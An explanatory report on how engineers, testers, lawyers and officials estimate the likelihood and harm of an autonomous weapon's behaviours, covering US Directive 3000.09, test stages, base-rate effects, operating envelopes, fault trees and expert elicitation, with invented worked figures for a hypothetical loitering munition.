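# Estimating how likely and how harmful an autonomous weapon's behaviours are, during design and testing

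## Autonomous weapons and the estimates made before they are used

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once a person activates it. Because nobody approves each shot, much of the judgement that a soldier would otherwise exercise when firing has to be made months or years earlier, as an estimate. Engineers, testers, lawyers and officials estimate how likely the weapon is to do particular things, such as strike a civilian vehicle, and how much harm that would cause. Militaries use these estimates to decide whether to build the weapon, whether to field it, and where commanders may use it.

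The definition follows the one in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the policy does not prohibit them, contrary to a number of news reports. The directive separates them from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who selects the target, so a missile with advanced guidance is semi-autonomous if a sailor picked the ship it steers towards, while a crude device that fires on anything matching a pattern is autonomous. The device is still autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it, and the directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

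The same hardware may or may not count as an autonomous weapon, depending on whether an operator must approve each attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but in practice an operator must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. An operator who refuses bad shots changes how often the drone makes them, so a rate measured with the operator in place does not apply to the drone alone.

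### Three weapons of rising difficulty

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, its computer tracks approaching objects, checks their speed and course against criteria that programmers wrote, and fires at any that meet them. The gun has this mode because the crew has only seconds to respond to a missile. Its job is fairly narrow, since few other things at sea are small, very fast and heading straight for the ship.

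A Patriot battery, the US Army's long-range air-defence system, has a harder task. In automatic mode, its computer sorts radar tracks into aircraft, ballistic missiles and other types, mostly by how they fly. It also sends an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, and it launches interceptors at the tracks it classes as threats unless the crew intervenes. Programmers wrote these rules too, but friendly and civilian aircraft share the sky with the targets, so a rule that works well in an empty sky may work badly in a crowded one.

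Loitering munitions are small aircraft with a warhead. They circle over an area until they find something to attack, then dive into it. They can work without machine learning. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, homes in on radar transmitters, and the signal from a working radar is fairly easy to recognise. Finding a vehicle by its appearance is much harder. Just Security cites the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. It can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator.

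Sources disagree about whether the V2U does this. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says Russia has come closest with the V2U but that no one has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". It later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so its position is not entirely clear. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. End-to-end autonomy, as CSIS describes it, includes planning a route, navigating without GPS and choosing how to strike. The directive's test is less demanding, because a munition that selects and engages targets counts as autonomous even if a human planned its entire route.

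Suppose an army orders a loitering munition that uses familiar technology to hunt armoured vehicles. The operator marks an area on a map, sets a time limit and launches the munition, which flies a search pattern with a camera pointed at the ground. Its software scores each detected object on how much it looks like an armoured vehicle, and the munition attacks when the score passes a threshold that the designers chose. The operator can send an abort command while the radio link holds.

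Under the directive the weapon is autonomous, because "armoured vehicles in this area" is a class of targets and no operator has picked out a particular group. Other cases are less clear. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance flight spotted twenty minutes earlier. This looks semi-autonomous, but if the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the drones start searching for them one by one, it is no longer obvious that a human selected the targets.

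### Written rules and learned components

The invented munition scores objects with a learned component, which is software whose behaviour was set by training on data and not written out by programmers. To make one, developers collect many images and label each with what it contains, such as a tank, a lorry, a tractor or an empty field. They feed the images to a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, which produces a guess for each image. A training program compares each guess with the label and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this over the whole collection many times. Finally, the developers test the network on labelled images that they kept out of the training. A good score is evidence that the network has learned something more general than the particular pictures it was trained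 on, at least for similar pictures.

When a written rule sets how fast an object must be moving before a gun will fire, a reviewer can find that line of code and work out what happens just below that speed. The trained network has no such line for tracks or turrets. Its behaviour depends on all its parameters together, and nobody can tell from reading them how it will score a tractor with a long metal boom, half hidden by trees. The practical way to find out is to test it on one, so estimates for learned components depend heavily on testing and on which objects and conditions the testers chose.

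Once training ends, developers can fix a model's parameters to produce a frozen model, a learned component that no longer changes. Every munition then carries the same network that was tested, so the test results at least concern the model in use. With online learning, the model keeps learning after fielding, so the weapon's behaviour can change and earlier test results may no longer describe it. In a common middle case, an army uses a frozen model for, say, a year and then replaces it with a retrained one. The replacement is also frozen, but it is a different model, so somebody has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

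### Who makes the estimates, and who relies on them

Engineers make the first estimates on paper, during design. They list what the weapon might do wrong, judge how likely and how harmful each item is, and decide which safeguards are worth their cost and weight. For the invented munition, they might ask how often it would mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and whether to raise the score threshold even though it would then miss more real targets. The estimates go first to the engineers' colleagues, then to the officials who decide whether the project should enter formal development. In the American system, that phase begins at a set milestone or after a review of the preliminary design. At that point there may be prototypes, but there is no finished weapon.

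Developmental testing comes next. The developer and the military's programme office check the parts, and then the whole weapon, against its specification, usually in controlled conditions. They might fly the munition's camera over parked tanks and lorries at several heights and times of day. Engineers use the results to find and fix faults, so the weapon keeps changing while they gather evidence about it. In the United States, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees this testing and evaluates it to assess the risk of failures.

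In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in conditions meant to resemble war, against a mock enemy who hides, jams signals and sets out decoys. These tests check whether the weapon works for the people who will use it, whereas earlier tests check whether it meets its specification. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which is separate from the developers, judges the results for the programmes it oversees. Under the directive, it must say whether the testing gives "sufficient confidence" that the probability and consequences of failures are as low as policy requires.

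Lawyers need the estimates as well. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use, in some or all circumstances, of any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. It doesn't prescribe a method. The United States never ratified the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own rules, and the directive requires a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding. A lawyer reviewing the invented munition has to know whether it can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, and in what conditions it no longer can. Only the engineers and testers can answer that factual question, but their answer doesn't settle what the law counts as foreseeable harm.

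For many autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense also requires senior approval at two stages. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that the design and the military's plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, the Vice Chairman and two under secretaries, one of whom was not part of the first review, must verify that the tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that a monitoring regime is in place. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

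Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review if they defend crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden attack and fire only at objects, not people. This exemption would cover a Phalanx or a Patriot battery in its usual role, but not the invented munition. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

The commander comes last, and must use the weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. In effect, this sets an operating envelope, the stated range of situations in which the weapon is approved for use. If testers flew the hypothetical munition only over open farmland in summer, a commander who launches it over a snow-covered town has no estimate to rely on.

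### What official policy asks for

The stated purpose of Directive 3000.09 is to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. The version the directive replaced, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), used the same phrase about probability and consequences.

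Two definitions in the glossary of the 2023 text are important here. The first, of failure, covers much more than broken parts. Human error, jamming, decoys, other enemy action and unanticipated situations on the battlefield can all cause one, so an estimate limited to malfunctions would leave out much of what the policy covers. If the invented munition dives on a tractor because the tractor looked like a tank, that is a failure in the directive's sense even if every component worked exactly as built.

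The directive's glossary defines "minimizing" as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. This does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never engaged anything would achieve that. The definition is sensible, but it makes the policy depend on comparing an estimate with a limit that the directive does not state. Instead, the directive has the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also gives no number for "sufficient confidence".

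Public argument about these weapons can be just as short of numbers. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for this. That is a claim about probability, and readers can't really assess it without knowing which behaviours and situations it covers and how reliable would be enough. The Pentagon is not publicly known to be using such models inside autonomous weapons.

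The directive is more specific about testing. Every system must go through verification and validation (checking that the system matches its specification and that the specification meets users' needs), followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests must cover adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures, and they must include analysis of unanticipated behaviour. For systems with AI, testers must also confirm that the military can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. The required standard of testing rises with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so someone must judge how severe those consequences could be before deciding how much testing is enough to estimate probability.

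After the first round of operational testing, the directive requires new tests whenever the system changes, to show that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must also look for new "operating states", the conditions the system can be in, such as searching, tracking or attacking. This idea suits software made of written rules better than learned components, because retraining a network can change which vehicles the munition attacks without changing the list of states. The directive also requires testers to identify "other relevant changes", which probably matters more for a learned component than looking for new states.

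All of this may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The memorandum's stated purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, and people disagree about how far faster fielding is compatible with adequate testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a House committee's version of the annual defence bill also instructs the Pentagon to update its directive.

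Searches up to early December 2026 found no new version, so the public does not know whether the Pentagon has finished an update or what it says about testing. Some of the new guidance may never be public, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex and for publishing the testing methods only "where appropriate". In the memorandum, the White House calls for AI systems to be robust, and defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive applies that definition literally, testers will have to produce estimates for those outside conditions, where they have the least evidence.

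NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody finds out whether the estimate made before fielding was right. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it can't show how widely the guidance is followed.

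## What is estimated: a behaviour in a situation

Nobody can check an estimate against later events without knowing what it estimates. If an engineer reports that a munition makes a mistake one time in a thousand, a commander doesn't know what counts as a mistake, in what conditions the engineer measured it, or what the thousand things were. An estimate needs to specify a behaviour, a situation and a unit, because changing any of them can change the number a great deal.

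### Behaviours, situations and units

A behaviour is something the weapon does or fails to do that an observer could record. Diving on a bus is a behaviour, and so is continuing the dive after the operator has sent an abort command. Misreading the scene is not a behaviour, because an observer couldn't record it. Testers have to count behaviours, and different software faults can produce the same one.

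*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) discusses an Uber test car that had recently killed a pedestrian. Investigators had not yet reported, and the paper lists several possible explanations. The software may have mistaken the pedestrian for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, misjudged where the pedestrian was, or predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it may have recognised the danger but left the response to the human driver, because the software raised so many false alarms. Engineers need to know which explanation is right before they can fix the car, but an observer would have recorded the same behaviour in every case: the car did not stop for a pedestrian.

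A situation is the set of conditions in which a behaviour occurs: the terrain, the weather, the objects present, what the enemy is doing and the state of the communications link. Two encounters belong to the same situation if nobody has a good reason to expect the weapon to behave differently in them. "Daylight" is probably too broad, since a low sun casts long shadows that change a vehicle's outline. But if testers separated situations by tenths of a degree in temperature, almost every test would be its own situation, and they would have too few tests of each to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

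For this munition the most useful unit is the encounter, one occasion on which the weapon must decide whether to engage an object. An error rate per camera picture can be misleadingly low. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and keeps a tractor in view for 20 seconds. If the software scores one of those 200 pictures above the threshold and the munition dives, the error rate is 0.5% per picture but 100% per encounter, because the munition attacked the only tractor it met.

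Commanders tend to think in flights and missions. If the munition wrongly engages 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it meets, and it meets 20 an hour, it makes about 0.02 wrong engagements per flight hour. Over a two-hour mission with 40 encounters, the chance of a wrong engagement is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 3.9%. So 0.1%, 2% and 3.9% can all describe the same weapon. The last figure assumes that the munition finds no real target first and that the encounters are independent, which is doubtful if the same odd-looking tractor crosses its path several times. The hourly and per-mission figures also depend on how busy the roads are, so an army that measured them in a quiet district can't apply them to a crowded one.

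### What counts as going wrong

In a malfunction, some part of the weapon doesn't work as designed, perhaps because a control fin has jammed or a programmer made an error. A malfunction may harm nobody, for instance if the munition never leaves its launcher. An unintended engagement can happen without a malfunction. A missed target is a valid target that the weapon fails to engage. A weapon can also meet its specification exactly and still carry out an unlawful attack.

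Testers can easily undercount missed targets, because nothing visible happens when the munition flies past a tank. To count a miss, they have to know the tank was there. Misses also affect safety, since a commander whose munitions keep missing targets may launch more of them, and each additional one encounters more civilian vehicles.

Engineers can repair some errors, but others result from avoiding a different error. Sparrow and colleagues explain this with a radar that finds vehicles by their motion. Fast vehicles are easy for such a radar to detect, so if it misses them, something is broken. Slow vehicles are harder because wind can cause false alarms, and if engineers raise the detection threshold to avoid those alarms, the radar will miss more real vehicles. A parked vehicle may look exactly like its background, and then there may be no design using that sensor that performs as desired.

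A harmful behaviour can result from a deliberate design choice. Sparrow and colleagues report that Tesla's driver-assistance system ignored radar returns from stationary objects, because braking for every false alarm would also have been dangerous. On two occasions, cars using the system ran into stationary fire engines. The researchers think the system probably behaved as its designers intended, so a count of malfunctions would not have included either crash.

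The tractor that looks like a tank is the simplest of the hard cases for the munition. Striking it is an unintended engagement, but the munition may still meet its specification if the army accepted a weapon that wrongly engages up to 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. Whether anyone broke the law is a separate question. An honest mistake is not automatically a violation, and the answer depends partly on what precautions the people who launched the munition took.

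Surrendering soldiers are harder to classify. Suppose a tank has stopped and its crew are standing in the hatches with their hands up. The law of war forbids attacking people who have clearly shown that they intend to surrender and have stopped fighting. But the object below the munition is an armoured vehicle in the marked area, so a tester who checks only the type of vehicle will record a correct engagement. If the crew had walked well away, attacking the tank might be lawful, because an empty tank is still military equipment.

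Better target recognition wouldn't solve this. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish an incorrect world-model, in which the machine's information about its surroundings is false, from an incomplete one, in which the information is true but not enough for a good decision. The munition that attacks a tractor has an incorrect model, while the one that attacks the surrendering crew has an incomplete model, because its software has no category for surrender. They also point out that a network trained on labelled examples can't learn to produce an output that nobody labelled. If the developers labelled their pictures only "tank", "lorry" and "tractor", the network can't report that a crew is surrendering.

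In the third case, the munition correctly identifies a tank, but the tank has driven up to a school since launch. The tank is still the intended target, but under the Department of Defense's directive the strike counts as an unintended engagement if it causes more collateral damage than is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The directive also requires weapons to complete an engagement within limits of time, area and other conditions that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or get further input from the operator. A short time limit helps, but a tank can reach a school in a few minutes, and the munition can't get that input if the radio link is down.

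All three cases depend on what somebody intended, though no operator picked out the object that was hit. In Just Security's example of the scattered tank formation, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack could be held responsible if the drones then broke the law. The practical way to estimate behaviour is to write the intention down beforehand in terms that an observer can check. For example, testers can count how often the munition dives on a tank within 100 metres of an occupied school. Lawyers can then judge whether those engagements were unlawful, since that is a legal conclusion testers can't count directly.

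### Combining situations into one probability

Once the testers have fixed a behaviour and a unit, they can combine its rates in different situations:

P(b) = sum over s of P(b given s) × P(s)

Here b is the behaviour and s is a situation. P(b given s) is the probability of the behaviour in that situation, and P(s) is the share of encounters that take place in it. The result is an average of the P(b given s) values, weighted by P(s). The situations must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that can happen, because leaving a situation out of the sum amounts to assuming it never happens.

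The table below uses invented figures for the munition. The behaviour is engaging a civilian vehicle, and the unit is one encounter with such a vehicle.

| Situation | Share of encounters, P(s) | Rate in that situation, P(b given s) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open farmland, clear air | 80% | 0.02% | 0.016% |
| Village, clear air | 15% | 0.16% | 0.024% |
| Smoke or dust | 5% | 1.2% | 0.060% |
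| All encounters | 100% | | 0.1% |

The overall rate of wrong engagements is 1 in 1,000, but 60% of them come from the 5% of encounters in smoke or dust. If smoke is more common than expected, the overall rate rises even though the weapon has not changed.

Testers can learn about P(b given s) by putting vehicles in a field, making smoke and recording what the munition does. They can't learn from these tests how much smoke there will be in next year's war, so intelligence officers have to estimate P(s). They might use weather records, traffic counts, reports on how many civilians have fled, and knowledge of how the enemy fights. Enemy troops can also change P(s) by lighting fires or parking among civilian lorries.

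Sparrow and colleagues argue that the distribution of situations an autonomous system will face is likely to be unknown, even without an adversary. They conclude that testing a random sample of situations can't solve the problem, because nobody knows which distribution to sample from. That seems right if the aim is a single reliable figure for P(b), but testers can still put bounds on it. A weighted average lies between its lowest and highest components, so if the three situations in the table cover everything, the overall rate is between 0.02% and 1.2% whatever the weights. Testers can also report the rate for each situation separately and let the commander, who may know that the harvest has started or that a village is empty, judge which rates matter.

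### Why a rare error can account for many of the strikes

The share of civilian vehicles that the munition attacks differs from the share of its attacks that are on civilian vehicles. Suppose that over a campaign an army's munitions encounter 10,000 civilian vehicles and 100 armoured ones. They wrongly attack 10 of the civilian vehicles and correctly attack 90 of the armoured ones. The munitions then make an error in 0.1% of their encounters with civilian vehicles, but 10% of their attacks are errors.

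The reason is that civilian vehicles outnumber armoured ones by a hundred to one, so even a very small rate produces a noticeable number of strikes. The share gets worse as armoured vehicles become rarer:

| Armoured vehicles met | Right engagements | Wrong engagements | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 53% |
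| 1 | 0.9 (on average) | 10 | 92% |

The munition and the number of civilian vehicles (10,000) are the same in every row. An army that tested the munition with equal numbers of tanks and tractors would see about one wrong engagement for every 900 right ones, and could easily expect something similar in the field. With only 100 armoured vehicles present, engineers would have to cut the error rate to about 1 in 11,000 encounters with civilian vehicles, without missing any more tanks, to bring the share of engagements that are wrong down to 1 in 100.

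Overall accuracy is even less informative. In the original example the munition makes 20 errors in 10,100 encounters, counting the 10 tanks it misses, so it is right 99.8% of the time. A munition that never attacked anything would be right 99% of the time.

The share of wrong strikes can also mislead. It falls when there are more tanks, but the munitions hit ten civilian vehicles in every row of the table, so the people in those vehicles are no safer. A commander needs the number of civilian vehicles hit to know how much harm to expect, and the share of wrong strikes to know what proportion of strikes achieve their purpose.

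### The operating envelope

The operating envelope states where the weapon is approved for use, which limits the situations that belong in the sum. If the army forbids using the munition in smoke or dust, the invented rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,400, but the weapon also becomes less useful, because battlefields are often smoky.

A good envelope is difficult to write. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* divides the job into three parts: the things the system may have to interact with, what it can do by itself, and the scenarios in which it does so. The paper warns that a complete definition could be intractable in a complex, open environment. For the munition, the envelope might specify open farmland, daylight, no snow and at least three kilometres of visibility, all of which a commander can check before launch. A rule that no tractors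 resembling tanks may be present would be more directly relevant, but nobody could check it.

Even a modest envelope contains a huge number of situations. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines coverage as the range of input conditions under which the system is understood. It lists ten weather factors, including cloud, wind, sun angle and visibility, and about eight terrain factors, such as vegetation, obstacles and snow. Giving each of those 18 factors only four values produces nearly 69 billion combinations, which would take about 130,000 years to test at one encounter a minute. That count leaves out vehicles, bystanders and enemies. With those included, the guidebook estimates "billions to trillions of combinations".

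The number somewhat overstates the difficulty. Many combinations are impossible, such as snow in a heatwave, and air pressure probably has little effect on what a camera sees. If testers knew which factors mattered, they could ignore most of the rest, but with learned components they often don't know. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a car that might stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Testers who showed it only real stop signs would conclude that it recognised stop signs.

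Repeating one test many times shows how much the weapon's behaviour varies in that situation, but it doesn't cover any other situations. The guidebook recommends statistical methods for spreading a limited number of tests across the factors. Sparrow and colleagues argue that such methods can't guarantee adequate coverage, because a small change in conditions may produce a large change in behaviour. The guidebook offers no such guarantee, so the two positions are compatible. Spreading the tests well improves coverage, but they can still miss the one kind of tractor that the munition misidentifies.

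The guidebook also advises testers to start with large batches of cheap tests, then spend expensive ones on conditions where the result is in doubt, because they learn little from a test that the system is sure to pass or fail. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the resulting tests are deliberately unrepresentative. If the munition attacks 5% of the civilian vehicles in tests chosen for their difficulty, that is P(b given s) for difficult situations. Testers need to weight it by how often those situations occur before anyone uses it as an overall rate.

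Approving an envelope also doesn't ensure that the weapon will stay within it. Smoke can drift across the search area after launch, and soldiers find new uses for their equipment. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later needed to hit moving vehicles and worked out how to do it with the same bomb. They could adjust their aim and judge the results as they went, whereas an army that finds a new use for the autonomous munition can rely only on the munition's software.

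## Estimates made before there is anything to test

When engineers first sketch the invented munition, no prototype has flown, so they have no encounters to count. Any estimate of how often it would attack a civilian vehicle comes mostly from their judgement.

### Two meanings of probability

A probability can be a frequency, such as one wrong attack per 1,000 encounters over a long run, or a degree of belief, meaning how strongly somebody expects something given what they know. "There is a 10% chance that this network confuses tractors with tanks" is a degree of belief, because the network either has that weakness or doesn't. Design-stage numbers are usually degrees of belief, even when they look like frequencies. An engineer who writes "1 in 1,000" before anything exists is stating a belief about what the frequency will be.

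Beliefs can be uncertain because of chance or because of ignorance. Suppose one engineer thinks that glare will cause the munition to attack one tractor in ten, more or less at random. Over 20 tractors, this engineer expects two attacks on average, with a 12% chance of none. A colleague thinks there is a 10% chance that the training pictures included no tractors with long booms, in which case the munition will attack every such tractor. Over 20 tractors with long booms, the colleague also expects two attacks on average, but with a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of 20.

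Both engineers would give 10% for the next tractor. Testing the software on one tractor with a boom would settle the question about the training pictures, but settling the question about glare would take many trials. After those trials, glare would still cause the munition to make a mistake one time in ten unless the designers added a safeguard.

### Listing the dangerous behaviours

Engineers have to identify a possible behaviour before they can estimate how likely or harmful it is, and they can search for behaviours in two directions. An event tree starts from a cause, such as a lost radio link, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts from a harm, such as a strike on a civilian vehicle, and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it.

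*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this kind of analysis suits a power grid better than a neural network. Analysts can divide a grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine the failure rates of those parts, but they can't easily divide a trained network this way. In a fault tree for the munition, "the software mistakes a tractor for a tank" therefore has to be a single box, and somebody has to supply its probability.

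System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for commands that could be dangerous even when no part is broken. The Department of Defense testing guidebook describes four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, is given, comes too early, too late or out of order, lasts too long, or stops too soon. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command.

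An abort command sent too late may turn the munition away from a tank and into a house. The operator may not send one at all if the video lags by three seconds and still shows an empty field. Every part works as designed in both cases, so a search for broken parts could miss these hazards.

The guidebook summarises a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between human and software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe may itself have been unsafe. This is good evidence that the earlier processes missed safety issues. It is weaker evidence for STPA in particular, since a team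 using another method might also have found problems on a second look. The guidebook warns that the quality of the results depends on the analysts. STPA also doesn't directly produce a probability or a severity.

Checklists draw on concerns that other people have already raised. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), written for the American research organisation CNA, lists 565 "risk elements" collected from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. It groups them into 13 dimensions. One covers whether the system can identify people and objects protected from attack. Another covers whether a mission lasts so long, or ranges so far, that the original risk assessment no longer holds.

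Each element is a question, so a procurement office can turn it into a contract requirement and a commander can consider it before an operation. Including opponents was sensible, because they have a motive to think of failures that a developer might overlook. But several dimensions concern legal accountability, record-keeping and training. These matter, but they aren't behaviours of the weapon, and nobody could estimate a rate per encounter for them.

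*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a shorter list of questions about the output of an AI component. The questions include whether the component's errors follow a pattern, whether a small change in the input changes the output a lot, and whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. Analysts then trace each failure forwards to its effects and backwards to its causes. For the munition, they might find that a moving shadow pushes the score back and forth across the threshold. This is much more dangerous if one high score can trigger a dive than if the score has to stay high for two seconds. Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an imaginary air-traffic system, so its value for weapons is untested.

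None of these methods can show that a list of behaviours is complete. Gleirscher (2019) points out in *Risk Structures* that a risk model often labels only some of a machine's possible states as safe or dangerous. A behaviour that nobody listed gets no estimate, so the total is the same as if its probability were zero.

### A small fault tree for the munition

Suppose a farmer is driving a tractor just outside the marked search area. The munition strikes it only if three things go wrong: the software classifies the tractor as an armoured vehicle, the geographic check (which compares the target's position with the marked area) fails, and the munition doesn't receive the operator's abort message. Assume for now that the operator always notices the mistake and sends the message in time.

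The invented probabilities are 0.1% for the wrong classification, 1% for the failed check and 5% for the lost message. If the three are independent, so that one failure makes the others no more likely, the analyst can multiply them:

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million encounters

But if the munition finds its position by satellite navigation, an enemy who jams radio signals may disrupt both the geographic check and the abort message. Suppose this happens in 4% of encounters:

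| Failure | With jamming (4% of encounters) | Without jamming (96%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geographic check fails | 19% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Abort message not received | 95% | 1.25% | 5% |
| All three | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 138,000 |

Each failure is as common overall as before, but a strike is now more than 14 times as likely. Nearly all the risk comes from the few encounters with jamming.

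Classification errors can have the same cause as the other two failures. If the troops who jam signals also light fires, every jammed encounter takes place in smoke, where the munition's error rate in this invented example was 1.2%. The overall classification error rate can still be 0.1%, but all three failures coincide about once in 11,500 encounters. Over 100,000 encounters with tractors near the boundary, the army should expect about nine strikes, whereas the original multiplication gave a 1 in 20 chance of at least one.

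The correct general formula allows for the connection:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The estimate needs conditional probabilities, which are harder to judge because an engineer who knows the radio well may know little about the satellite receiver or the enemy's habits.

Omitting a branch can distort the estimate as much as overlooking a shared cause. If the operator notices only half of the mistakes and the link delivers 95% of abort commands, the probability that the abort fails is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95, or 52.5%. Even with no jamming and full independence, this raises the strike rate from 1 in 2 million to about 1 in 190,000.

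### Asking experts for the inputs

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a widely used method for getting such inputs from experts and checking how good they are. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains the method. An expert gives three values for each unknown quantity. For example, an expert asked how many of 10,000 tractors the munition would misclassify in clear air might answer 1, 10 and 200. This expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 1, a 5% chance that it is above 200, and even odds that it is above or below 10. The wide range shows how uncertain the expert is, which a single best guess of 10 would hide.

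The experts also answer perhaps ten questions whose answers they don't know but the analysts do, or soon will. For the munition, these might concern unpublished trials of an older target-recognition system. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work, because doing well on them doesn't predict how well someone will do in their own field.

If an expert's 90% ranges are accurate, about one true answer in ten should fall outside them. With ten questions, three or more answers would fall outside an accurate expert's ranges about 7% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time. The method uses a probability of this kind as the expert's accuracy score. A separate score rewards narrow ranges, because a range that covers every possible answer is no help. The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, exclude experts whose accuracy score is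 below a cutoff, and take a weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

Experts' distributions should be averaged, not the ends of their ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends produces a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's own range but which neither expert believes.

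Most experts do badly on the test questions. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which 320 experts each answered between seven and 17 of them. Only 87 had accuracy scores above 0.05, the usual cutoff for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and more than half scored below 0.005. When the collection had grown to 49 studies and 530 experts, about three quarters still scored below 0.05. One review examined six panels and found that experts' ratings of each other matched experience and publications but not performance on the test questions.

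These figures may be too harsh on the experts. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, notes that the accuracy score assumes independent questions. If the questions share a cause, one surprise can push many answers outside an expert's ranges at once. Ten questions about one older system would have this problem if they all came from trials in the same hazy fortnight. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. The effect may be smaller in real studies, but some of the experts who failed were probably unlucky rather than poor judges.

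Researchers also disagree about whether weighting experts by their scores is worthwhile. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of 49 studies, but they judged the results by the method's own formula, accuracy multiplied by narrowness. Equal weighting had the higher average accuracy score, 0.54 against 0.43, and performance weighting won because its ranges were narrower. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to the use of this formula in an earlier comparison, which Cooke's method won in 44 of 45 studies. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compared methods by how much probability they gave to the true answers, and found that a different way of combining experts usually beat Cooke's.

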